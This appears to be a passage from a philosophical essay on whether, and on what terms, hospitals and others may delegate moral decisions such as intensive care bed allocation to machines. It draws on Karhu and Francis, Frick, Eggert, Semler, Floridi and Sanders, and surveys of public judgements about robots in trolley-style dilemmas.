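The Principle of Full Information doesn't forbid giving Ali his drug, because the drug might save him, in which case giving it would be better. Someone could still object to the move from 4 to 5, since giving all three drugs guarantees that a healthy person will die and giving one does not. But an operator who gave the drugs one at a time would reach the same result, and it is hard to say which patient she should have left with a 2/3 chance of death. The argument seems to succeed, at least for people who share the common judgement about Case One. Utilitarians don't share it, since they would give the drug in Case One too, so they have no reason here to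 reject the Reduction to Acts Thesis.

### How far ex ante interests go

If every act in everyone's interest ex ante were permissible, some horrible programs would be too. Karhu and Francis mention an example from Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, in which a community fits its ambulances with an AI braking system. Nobody can make the ambulance stop for a pedestrian if stopping would cost the lives of a larger number of patients on board. In another, from Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White, machines kill healthy people and use their organs to save several others. Either program might improve everyone's chance of survival, but most people would reject both.

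Karhu and Francis claim only that ex ante interests provide *some* justification. This is enough for the Medical Robot, where all the patients are in the same situation and their risks fall by half. But real patients rarely have equal chances. If a hospital's software withdrew one patient's ventilator whenever this would save two others, a frail patient who expected to lose hers could object, just as Suarez could object to a machine that was accurate only on average.

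Johann Frick, a contractualist, would restrict these justifications further. His Decomposition Test divides a procedure into stages and allows us to adopt it only if an agent's action at every stage can be justified to each person *at that time*. He treats a programmed machine as a stand-in for an agent. The Medical Robot fails the test because, once the disease has reached stage A, nobody could justify giving the drug to Ali.

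Frick defends the test with an example about 100 children who have paraplegia. A doctor can start an automatic process that chooses ten by lottery, performs lethal experiments on them, and uses the results to cure the other 90. This seems monstrous. Yet Frick thinks the doctor may give all 100 a risky pill that would kill about ten of them and cure the rest. Each child has a 90 percent chance of a cure in both cases. He says the difference is that in the first case a machine does something to ten identified children that nobody could justify to them.

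Karhu and Francis answer that when a machine acts, there may be no human action at that moment to justify. People must justify their earlier acts of programming and starting it. They also change Frick's example. Suppose the doctor presses a button that immediately kills ten children at random, and then experiments on their bodies. None of the children had objected to such experiments. No stage harms children already identified as the losers, so the procedure should pass Frick's Decomposition Test. But it seems just as bad as the original. This suggests that both procedures are wrong because they kill children to use their bodies, whereas giving the risky pill doesn't involve this. The changed example removes Frick's main reason for applying the test to machines, though it doesn't prove that the test is false.

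### Switching the machine off

Suppose the hospital programs the Medical Robot to give the drug, the disease reaches stage A, and a nurse can still switch the robot off. If it would be wrong for her to give Ali the drug, she apparently ought to stop the robot, in which case it was pointless to program it that way.

Karhu and Francis suggest two ways out. They could limit their claim to machines that nobody can override. Programmers who know that someone will override the machine would then have no reason to program it that way. This is consistent, but it makes the argument much less useful to a hospital, because the EU's AI Act will require that people can stop high-risk systems, and the review after 500 cases depends on being able to switch back to human doctors.

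Alternatively, the earlier justification might permit the nurse to leave the robot alone. Karhu and Francis compare this to a lottery. Ten people could each get ten units of some resource, or eight could get twelve and two could get five. If they draw lots for places in the unequal division, each person gets 10.6 units on average. The resource could still be divided equally after the draw, but the two losers have had a fair chance, as Ali did, and it seems right to respect the result.

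This second reply is the one that matters in practice, and it may be hard to accept at Ali's bedside. The losers of the lottery get five units each, while Ali would die from a drug he personally didn't need. Anyone who thinks the nurse must intervene should also expect her to intervene, and should therefore doubt that the hospital could offer the patients a 1/3 risk.

### Permissions and excuses that machines lack

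Karhu and Francis argue that machines may sometimes do what a human may not. Eggert, who describes autonomous systems as agents without duties, gives reasons why the rules for machines might have to be stricter. Humans have permissions and excuses that don't apply to machines.

Humans have an agent-relative permission to favour themselves, so nobody generally has to give up her own life to save five strangers. Eggert asks whether a self-driving car may give its passenger's life the same priority, and calls this the problem of partiality. A state has to regard all its citizens' lives as equally valuable, so perhaps regulators must require cars to minimise harm overall. The car then couldn't give its passenger's life the priority that she may give it herself. Eggert doesn't settle whether manufacturers, governments or owners should have the authority to choose.

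This is consistent with the Reduction to Acts Thesis, which compares the machine with an *impartial* human. A stranger steering the car by remote control wouldn't be entitled to favour the passenger either. But Eggert's argument counts against the looser idea, probably held by many buyers, that a car should drive as its owner would be allowed to.

Eggert's other example is soldiers who kill innocent people. Many are at least partly excused because they acted under duress or couldn't find out the facts. Excuses don't apply to an autonomous weapon, since nobody could blame it in the first place. Eggert infers that the principles of just conduct must be considerably more restrictive for autonomous weapons than for human soldiers.

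That inference is questionable, because excusing someone for breaking a rule does not mean the rule permitted the act. A terrified soldier who kills a civilian has still broken the rule against killing civilians, although we blame him less because of his terror. If engineers programmed a weapon to follow the same rule, they would have no reason to add an exception for terror. We might hold the weapon to a higher standard by tolerating fewer violations, but the rule would be the same.

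Eggert combines these points into what she calls double divergence. She assumes that the same moral principles govern humans everywhere, whether they are driving to work or fighting a war. Machines seem to need different principles for different tasks. A self-driving car should aim to minimise harm overall, while an autonomous weapon should attack only people who have made themselves liable to attack, for instance by posing an unjust threat. Both principles also differ from those that govern humans in the same situations.

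A simpler description is that one principle might cover both cars and weapons, forbidding harm to people who aren't liable to be harmed and requiring us to limit the harm we can't avoid. Almost nobody a car encounters is liable to be killed, so its program needs only the part about limiting harm. A weapon's program has to distinguish people who are liable from those who aren't. Human drivers and soldiers also receive very different instructions, but Eggert doesn't think they are subject to different moralities.

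Eggert raises one possibility that would make the rules for machines looser. Pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people may be wrong partly because the person who pushes treats him as a mere tool. A robot would presumably lack that attitude, so it might be permissible to let a robot push him. Eggert calls this "perverting permissibility" and suggests avoiding it by focusing on the victims' rights, for example with a rule that weapons must never kill civilians.

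The attitude may not disappear, though. Someone who programs a robot to push people off footbridges intends it to use them as tools, even if she doesn't know who they will be. This also explains why it would be wrong to start the automatic experiment on the children.

### What people expect of robots

Psychologists have tested whether the public holds robots to different rules than humans. Many of the experiments use a story in which a repairman or repair robot in a coal mine sees a train with no working brakes. If the train stays on course, it will hit a wall and kill the four miners on board. Diverting it to a side track would save them but kill a miner working there.

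In two online experiments with 316 people, reported in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) found that participants expected a robot more strongly than a human to divert a train, sacrificing one miner to save the others, and blamed the robot more if it didn't. In three later studies, reported in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found that people blamed robots more for doing nothing than for diverting the train, but blamed humans more for diverting it than for doing nothing.

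These experiments measure two kinds of judgement. Norm judgements concern what an agent may or should do, and people can make them before it acts. Blame judgements come afterwards and also depend on the agent's reasons and on whether it could have prevented the harm. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, expected blame to vary less between cultures than norms. An earlier Japanese study hadn't found the American pattern, but it used different methods. The new experiments, one in Japan and one in both Japan and the United States, used closely matched versions of the story. People in both countries blamed the robot more for failing to act, though the norms they applied differed somewhat. In the first experiment, 16 percent of the Japanese participants who read about a robot rejected it as a target for moral judgement, compared with an average of 32 percent in three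 American studies.

The difference in blame has held up better than the difference in norms. According to *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026), thirteen studies reported by Malle and his co-authors in 2025 found that people held humans and robots to similar norms in dilemmas like the mine story, but blamed humans less than robots for doing nothing. That difference may not extend to other situations. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies of humans and machines working together, in which blame depended on who had violated a norm, not on which of them was the machine.

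People want robots to consider more than the number of lives saved. *Innocence over utilitarianism*, which reports eight experiments with 3,752 people and a web survey of about 19,000, found that people judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* reports that human lifeguards could make either choice without harsher criticism, and that people accept a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but not a machine's, even when the circumstances and results are the same. In a study by Kneer and Viehoff that Chen and Xie cite, people were more likely to say that an AI system should put fairness ahead of total welfare when allocating scarce resources than to say this of a human. Patients might therefore want bed-allocation software to be fairer than Goodwill and less concerned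 with results.

Most of these studies compare a human's act with a robot's. The Reduction to Acts Thesis compares a human's act with an act of programming, and Chen and Xie tested that comparison directly. In August 2025 they gave each of 1,002 American adults one of four versions of the mine story.

| Who participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | It should happen |
|---|---|---|
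| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot described as programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot to divert it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the robot about the same, but they were more reluctant to sacrifice the single miner when the story mentioned the engineers. The comparison between the engineers and the repairman bears most directly on the thesis. The gap between them was about eight points on both questions and at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.050 and 0.058), so it is weak evidence of a real difference.

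If the difference is real, the public is stricter with programmers than with people who act on the spot, and so departs from the thesis in the opposite direction to Karhu and Francis. Chen and Xie suggest that people may dislike turning a tragic exception into a standing policy, or may object to giving such a decision to a machine at all. The second explanation would fit the aversion that Bigman and Gray found across nine studies in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. Some participants' written explanations also support it. When the story described the robot as programmed, 12.4 percent of the explanations mentioned that robots lack moral agency, but only 5.6 percent did when participants were judging the engineers themselves.

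The experiment doesn't test the argument from ex ante interests, because participants aren't told that the miners had equal chances of being on the side track. Suppose they were told that the engineers wrote the program before the mine assigned any shifts, when each of the five miners was equally likely to end up there. The program would then cut each miner's risk of dying in such an accident from 80 to 20 percent. If participants still judged the engineers more strictly than the repairman, it would be much clearer that they disagree with Karhu and Francis.

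### Old principles and a different act

If the Reduction to Acts Thesis is false, developers need a replacement. Karhu and Francis consider a Reduction to Dispositions Thesis. On this view, we may program a machine to act in a certain way if and only if an impartial human who expected to face the same pattern of situations would be permitted to acquire a disposition to act that way. Police programming the hostage robots would ask whether a human negotiator would be permitted to make herself someone who always shoots.

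They don't fully endorse this thesis. Acting morally may be part of a good life. If it is, the negotiator would damage her own life by becoming so ruthless, but a robot has no life to damage. It might also be bad in itself for people to be ruthless or to act wrongly, but not bad in the same way for a machine to behave as they do. If so, we could sometimes give a machine a disposition that no person should acquire.

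These cases do not require a new moral theory. The hostage case relies on ordinary facts about deterrence, and governments faced questions about nuclear threats long before anyone could delegate them to an AI system. In Case Two of the Medical Robot, a human directs the machine, and she may give the drug for the same reason that the programmer in Case Three may. She differs from the operator in Case One in what she knows. The machine matters because it can carry out her decision later, when a person in its place would know that Ali was the one who would die. The conflict between ex ante interests and the Principle of Full Information is a problem for common-sense morality, but it is not specific to machines, since it also arises for people who deliver aspirin.

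Eggert suggests, more radically, that there might be a third category besides doing harm and allowing it. We would treat "autonomising" harm as having some of the seriousness of doing harm, while recognising that a machine's actions aren't quite our own. The category would be most useful if machines did things that nobody could trace to a human choice. It adds little when a car brakes exactly as its engineers intended, because we can evaluate the engineers' choice directly.

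Karhu and Francis discuss only systems that behave as their programmers intend. Developers don't write a language model's responses to particular cases, and they may not know what dispositions training has given it. The companies whose models Huang tested presumably never decided that a model should be less willing to back a proposal when backing it meant saying "yes". Before letting such a system allocate a bed, a hospital has to ask which dispositions we may give a machine and also how confident the hospital must be about the disposition the software already has. Doctors already face this question of acceptable risk whenever they prescribe a drug they don't fully understand.

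## What would change if machines were moral agents

The bed-allocation software has no obligations of its own, so developers have to decide which rules it should follow. A later system that did have obligations would see that Suarez's missed diagnosis might give him a stronger claim, understand why, and change its decision if the records turned out to be wrong. Semler doesn't think any existing system can do this, but she sees no reason in principle why a future one couldn't, even without being conscious. Such a machine would avoid some objections to delegation, though fewer than one might expect.

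### Two grades of moral agency

Semler calls a being whose acts can be morally wrong a *deontic moral agent*. It needs mental states, such as beliefs and intentions, and moral concepts. A lion intends to kill a gazelle but has no concept of wrongness, so nobody thinks it acts wrongly. A *responsible moral agent* can also deserve blame. It has to change its behaviour when moral reasons change and understand how those reasons fit together.

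Most adults are responsible moral agents. Older children can act wrongly without being fully accountable. So can Lennie in the novel *Of Mice and Men*, who has a cognitive impairment and accidentally kills animals and then a woman. Psychopaths may be similar if they know which acts are wrong but don't treat this as a reason to avoid them.

Semler distinguishes Lennie's case from one of low responsibility, because responsibility comes in degrees, while a being's acts are either open to moral evaluation or not. We already separate wrongness from blame in single cases. If someone forces a man to steal his colleague's dog, the theft is still wrong, although the man may not be to blame. She infers that some beings could always be in this position, able to act wrongly without being to blame.

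If the hospital's software were a deontic moral agent, it could wrong Suarez by giving his bed to Webster. That would answer Eggert's worry about agents without duties. It would also answer Semler's complaint on behalf of Fabiana, the employee whom a machine selected for dismissal, because she could then say that the selection itself wronged her.

But the hospital would have a new problem, because a machine could then do wrong without anyone being to blame for it. Semler imagines a child put in charge of distributing welfare benefits. If the child distributes them unfairly, he acts wrongly but isn't accountable. Whoever appointed him is to blame for the appointment, but nobody is to blame for the unfair distribution. Semler considers this a genuine responsibility gap. A giraffe that guards a bank and wanders off with the money doesn't create one, since giraffes can't steal and the only wrong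 was the manager's decision to put it there. Today's software is like the giraffe. On this account, machines would create a responsibility gap by becoming capable of wrongdoing, and would close it only if they later became responsible.

The table applies Semler's distinction to the main objections to delegation.

| Objection to delegation | Machine that can act wrongly | Machine that can also be responsible |
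|---|---|---|
| It can't wrong anyone | Fails | Fails |
| It can't decide for moral reasons | Partly fails | Fails |
| Nobody is to blame for its wrongs | Stands | Fails, unless blame requires suffering |
| It may judge badly | Stands | Stands |
| People lose practice in moral judgement | Stands | Stands |
| Nobody has authorised it to decide | Stands | Stands |

The exception in the third row is for Sparrow, who holds that we can blame something only if we can punish it by making it suffer. The last three objections would stand even if machines were moral agents, because they apply to people too. Many responsible adults would allocate beds badly, and Goodwill would lose just as much practice if a colleague took over her decisions.

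### Would it matter who decides?

Suppose the hospital could buy a responsible moral agent that was as competent as Goodwill but not conscious. Semler calls the view that we should never care whether a human or an artificial moral agent makes a moral decision "Indifference". It has some appeal, because we have no reason to prefer one of two human doctors who are equally good at medicine and at moral judgement, and on this view, a machine is another such doctor.

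Semler tests the view with two cases. In the first, Mel's car breaks down and she asks a mechanic to move her up the queue so that she can get home to her sick cat. The mechanic has to weigh her request against the other customers' claims. It doesn't seem to matter whether the mechanic is human, provided that Mel gets a fair hearing and someone responsible to complain to. In the second, a military commander has to decide whether to send a soldier called Eleanor on an operation that might kill her. Semler thinks we should prefer a human commander, even if a machine would consider all the same reasons. She concludes that we should be indifferent between a human and a machine only when moral agency is all that matters.

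Two differences between humans and unconscious machines explain Semler's judgement about the commander. The first, which she calls the moral status asymmetry, is that the machine could wrong Eleanor but Eleanor could never wrong the machine, because Semler assumes that only conscious beings can be moral patients. The second, the affective asymmetry, is that the machine has no feelings. It could know that Eleanor was frightened and take her fear into account, but it couldn't be frightened for her or feel guilty if she died.

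Both differences limit the relationships people can have with the machine. Soldiers in a unit rely on mutual respect and solidarity, which a machine can't return. Semler compares the machine to a man who convincingly pretends to love his partner. The partner may be happy, but would see the relationship differently after learning the truth. Some users of Replika, a companion chatbot, say they love it. Semler accepts that their feelings are sincere and that the chatbot may do them good, but she thinks the relationship is as one-sided as a fan's attachment to a celebrity.

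The differences also affect what people can do after a wrong. Suppose a company spills oil because of how it is organised, and no employee is at fault. The company can pay for the damage, accept responsibility and change its procedures. The philosophers Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a corporation can in this way have the features of guilt that matter. Semler agrees that it can do what a guilty person does, but says we sometimes also want someone to feel bad about what happened. A machine, like the company, couldn't satisfy that wish. Its owners could also treat it in ways that would be monstrous with a person, such as reprogramming or destroying it after each mistake, or even punishing it for mistakes it hadn't made, if this led to better results.

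Machines would also have less permission to favour themselves. Philosophers usually base agent-relative permissions on the agent's own interests, and Semler thinks an unconscious machine has none that matter morally. It would therefore have to sacrifice itself to spare a human even a minor violation of her rights, unless other people's interests were at stake. This gives Eleanor one reason to prefer the machine, since it would have no excuse for risking her life to protect itself or its career. Even if she wants a comrade with something to lose, she might also want an impartial judge of which soldier should go.

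Semler would let artificial moral agents be mechanics, and perhaps doctors who carry out a single screening. She is more hesitant about long-term treatment, where patients may want a doctor who feels the gravity of their illness, and she suggests that the answer could depend on the patient. She would never allow such agents on juries, because she thinks a defendant should be judged by peers, and a machine isn't subject to the law it would apply. Semler borrows this argument from Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who think it important for democratic legitimacy that the people who make certain decisions could one day be subject to such decisions themselves.

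She finds some support in how we treat corporations. Many philosophers regard them as unconscious moral agents, yet nobody asks them to serve on juries. A jury as a group also lacks consciousness, but its members are conscious and can each feel bad about a mistaken verdict.

These criteria don't settle who should allocate the hospital's beds. Goodwill may meet Suarez only once, like a doctor at a screening, but Suarez could die because of the decision, just as Eleanor could die because of the commander's.

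Semler also stipulates that the human and the machine are equally competent, so her argument doesn't settle how much competence we should give up to have a human decide. Suppose human commanders bring back 95 of every 100 soldiers from dangerous operations and artificial ones bring back 97. Anyone who still prefers the human commanders has to explain why their capacity for grief justifies two more deaths, and the soldiers might not agree that it does. Semler claims only that we have a reason to prefer human deciders in some roles. She treats whether anyone has a *right* to one as a separate question.

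### Is it prejudice to prefer a human?

Preferring a human to an equally capable machine could look like speciesism, which is favouring others merely because they belong to one's own species. Semler (2025) denies this in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*. The relevant version of her argument compares conscious moral agents with unconscious ones, not humans with machines. Her reasons would count equally against a human body with no consciousness, if one could make decisions, but not against a conscious extraterrestrial.

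This is a good answer, but one of the two differences supports it better than the other. Imagine a juror whose medication has numbed his emotions. He follows the evidence and understands what prison would mean for the defendant, but he feels nothing about the verdict. Few people would want the court to remove him, though it should if jurors had to feel the weight of their decisions.

Semler could reply that Paul is still the defendant's peer, since other people can wrong him and he could end up on trial himself. That seems right, but it means that her case against artificial jurors depends mostly on moral status and hardly at all on feelings. She assumes without argument that moral status requires consciousness, though she acknowledges that some philosophers think an unconscious machine could have moral status. If they are right, she may have to base her case on feelings instead, and then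 Paul is a problem for it.

Prejudice also usually has a victim. If Semler is right about moral status, an unconscious machine can't be a victim, so the hospital doesn't wrong the machine by hiring Goodwill instead. But if the hospital chose a worse human decider because its managers disliked machines, the patients who lost beds through her mistakes would have a serious complaint. So would Marta, if a court insisted on giving her the biased judge.

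### If the machine were conscious

A conscious machine might be a moral patient, and much of Semler's argument would then no longer apply to it. The hospital could wrong the machine by refusing to hire it merely because it was artificial. The hospital would also have to ask whether it was wrong to make the machine work every night without pay, or to delete it after a bad month. Having interests of its own might give the machine agent-relative permissions, including permission to refuse the job, but would also make it less appealing as an impartial decider.

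Even a conscious machine might lack the right feelings. Semler notes that some philosophers distinguish consciousness in general, which includes the experience of seeing a square, from sentience, which is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A machine could in principle have the experience of seeing the ward without feeling good or bad about what happened there. It would then be no more able to feel guilty about Suarez than an unconscious machine.

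Even a machine with human-like feelings would never need an intensive care bed, so it could never change places with the patients. This can't be a decisive objection to letting it allocate the beds, since a man may allocate beds on a maternity ward. The objection is stronger against a machine juror, but legislators could remove part of the difference between the machine and defendants by making conscious machines subject to criminal law.

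The hospital would also have to find out whether its machine was conscious. Semler's theory is attractive partly because it lets us ask whether a machine is a moral agent without first settling whether it is conscious, but we would still have to settle that before deciding which roles the machine may fill. Even if two machines made identical decisions and passed every test of moral understanding, Semler would have to know which of them was conscious before she could say whether either may command Eleanor.

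### Keeping the theories and denying machines agency

Semler drops consciousness from the requirements for moral agency but otherwise keeps fairly traditional standards. Some philosophers also require consciousness, and conclude that ordinary ethical theories need no revision because machines without it can never be moral agents. Carissa Véliz, for example, calls algorithms "moral zombies". She argues that we care about morality because we imagine the pleasure or pain we might cause, and that nobody can act for moral reasons without caring.

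Semler answers with the example of a philosophical zombie, a being that functions exactly like a human but has no experiences. If it harms someone, it can explain why this was wrong and offer to pay for the victim's treatment. It doesn't know what the injury feels like, but it's hard to say why this should excuse it. Feelings also aren't the only possible motive for acting morally. Kantians think people should follow the moral law whatever they feel. An unconscious agent could also want others to do well, and might have fewer selfish desires than we do because it would get no pleasure from satisfying them.

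Véliz can reply that an agent must have felt *some* pain or pleasure to understand why suffering matters, which was also the difficulty with Semler's refugee example. Semler thinks her opponents should explain why this small amount of experience makes such a difference. She also admits that her claim is partly speculative, since nobody has met an unconscious being with moral understanding.

People who deny that machines are moral agents can still accept delegating many decisions to them. They regard bed-allocation software as a complicated tool, like a ventilator, and ask whether the hospital was right to install it and whether the hospital checks the results. Consequentialists and Kantians can share this view and still disagree about delegation, because it doesn't change their usual reasons.

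### Widening agency to systems without minds

In 2004 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders proposed a much broader account of moral agency, which they called "mind-less morality". They require three things of an agent:

- **Interactivity.** It responds to its surroundings by changing its own state.
- **Autonomy.** It can also change its state without anything outside prompting it.
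- **Adaptability.** It can change the rules by which it moves from one state to another.

Whether something meets these conditions depends on the *level of abstraction*, the set of features an observer chooses to describe. A nurse might notice that the hospital's software updates its list when a patient arrives, reorders the list overnight when nobody is using it, and changes how it ranks patients after a month of data on how they fared. At that level of abstraction, the software is an agent. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm.

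Floridi and Sanders' account lets people evaluate what a system does without first settling whether it has beliefs or feelings. They also distinguish being the source of a wrong from being to blame for it. Their example is Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were. Semler makes a similar distinction but thinks Oedipus is a poor example, since he could presumably be responsible for other things he did.

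An engineer who reads the software's code may see a fixed procedure for adjusting some numbers. At that level of description the rules never change, so the software isn't adaptable and therefore isn't an agent. Floridi and Sanders would accept that agency depends on the level of description. But Suarez wants to know whether the software owed him anything, and the answer shouldn't depend on whether a nurse or an engineer is describing the software.

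*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show how computers differ from human moral agents. It asks whether a program that changes its own code could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. That question is hard to answer by choosing a level of description, because a software company could then escape responsibility by describing its product as a nurse would see it.

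The three conditions are also too broad. A lion meets them all, since it reacts to a gazelle, hunts without a prompt and learns from its failures. But calling it a moral agent means giving up the idea that moral agents know what morality requires of them. Semler mentions a 2023 definition by DeepMind researchers that counts a thermostat as an agent if the process that created it is included. These definitions may be useful to engineers. Misselhorn defends the term "artificial agent" partly on the grounds that the designers of the Go-playing program AlphaGo couldn't anticipate its every move, but unpredictability doesn't give a program duties.

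Widening the definition of a moral agent in this way changes delegation less than it seems to. The hospital could say it had passed the decision from one moral agent to another, and engineers could correct or switch off a harmful agent without debating whether it deserved blame. But the software would be the same, so it still couldn't recognise that it had treated Suarez unfairly, and calling it a moral agent wouldn't lead anyone to apologise to him.

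### Standing that comes from relationships

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel reject the search for an inner property that makes something a moral agent. In *The Machine Question* (2012), Gunkel argues that any list of qualifying properties will leave something out, that consciousness has no agreed definition, and that we can't look inside another mind to check for it. Coeckelbergh points out that we treat other people as moral beings because of how they appear to us and how we live with them, without checking whether they are conscious. If a machine took part in our lives in the same way, he thinks that might be enough for us to treat it as a moral being too.

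Semler replies that appearances are good evidence among humans only because we know that other humans are conscious. A sincere apology and a fake one may sound the same, but we know the person apologising is at least capable of remorse. We can't take this for granted with a machine, so the same behaviour is weaker evidence. In her thought experiment, we even know that the machine lacks the feelings.

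Another worry about the relational view is that relationships can be unfair. A company could give its software a warm voice and a good memory for names, and patients might soon treat it as a member of staff. The overworked staff might barely speak to Suarez, whose English is limited and who may have few visitors. If standing came only from relationships, the software might have more standing than he did. Defenders of the relational view could say that the staff ought to relate to Suarez better. But they would need to say why, and the natural reason is that he can suffer and has a life of his own, which is an appeal to his properties.

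On the relational view, whether delegation is acceptable depends on the setting. A machine might be an acceptable decision-maker on one ward but not on another, depending on whether patients had come to trust it. This fits the idea that some decisions belong within relationships. But trust based on a pleasant voice is no evidence of good judgement, so a hospital that took this view would still have to test the machine and explain to patients what they were trusting.

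### The competent stranger

Full moral agency wouldn't be enough to justify delegation, even if everyone agreed that a machine had it. Suppose Helen, a retired judge who is wise, fair and knowledgeable about cancer, is visiting a friend in intensive care. She reads both files over Goodwill's shoulder and tells the nurses to give the bed to Suarez. Even if she chose correctly, Webster's son can fairly question her right to decide. Helen is conscious, responsible and very competent, but neither the hospital nor the patients asked her to make the decision.

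The hospital could give Helen the authority to decide by appointing her to its ethics committee. She would then have duties to both patients, rules to follow and colleagues who could overrule her. Her character and abilities would be the same as before, so her authority must come from the appointment. A machine that became a moral agent would be in the same position as Helen on the day of her visit, before she was appointed. Its new abilities might be a good reason to consider appointing it, but it would have no authority until someone did.

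Some decisions would be wrong for Helen to make even if she were formally appointed to make them. Ruth, who has to decide whether her mother should move to a nursing home, could authorise Helen to choose. Helen might visit every home in the area, feel real sympathy for Ruth's mother and pick the best room available. But Ruth's mother could still be hurt that her daughter hadn't visited any of them.
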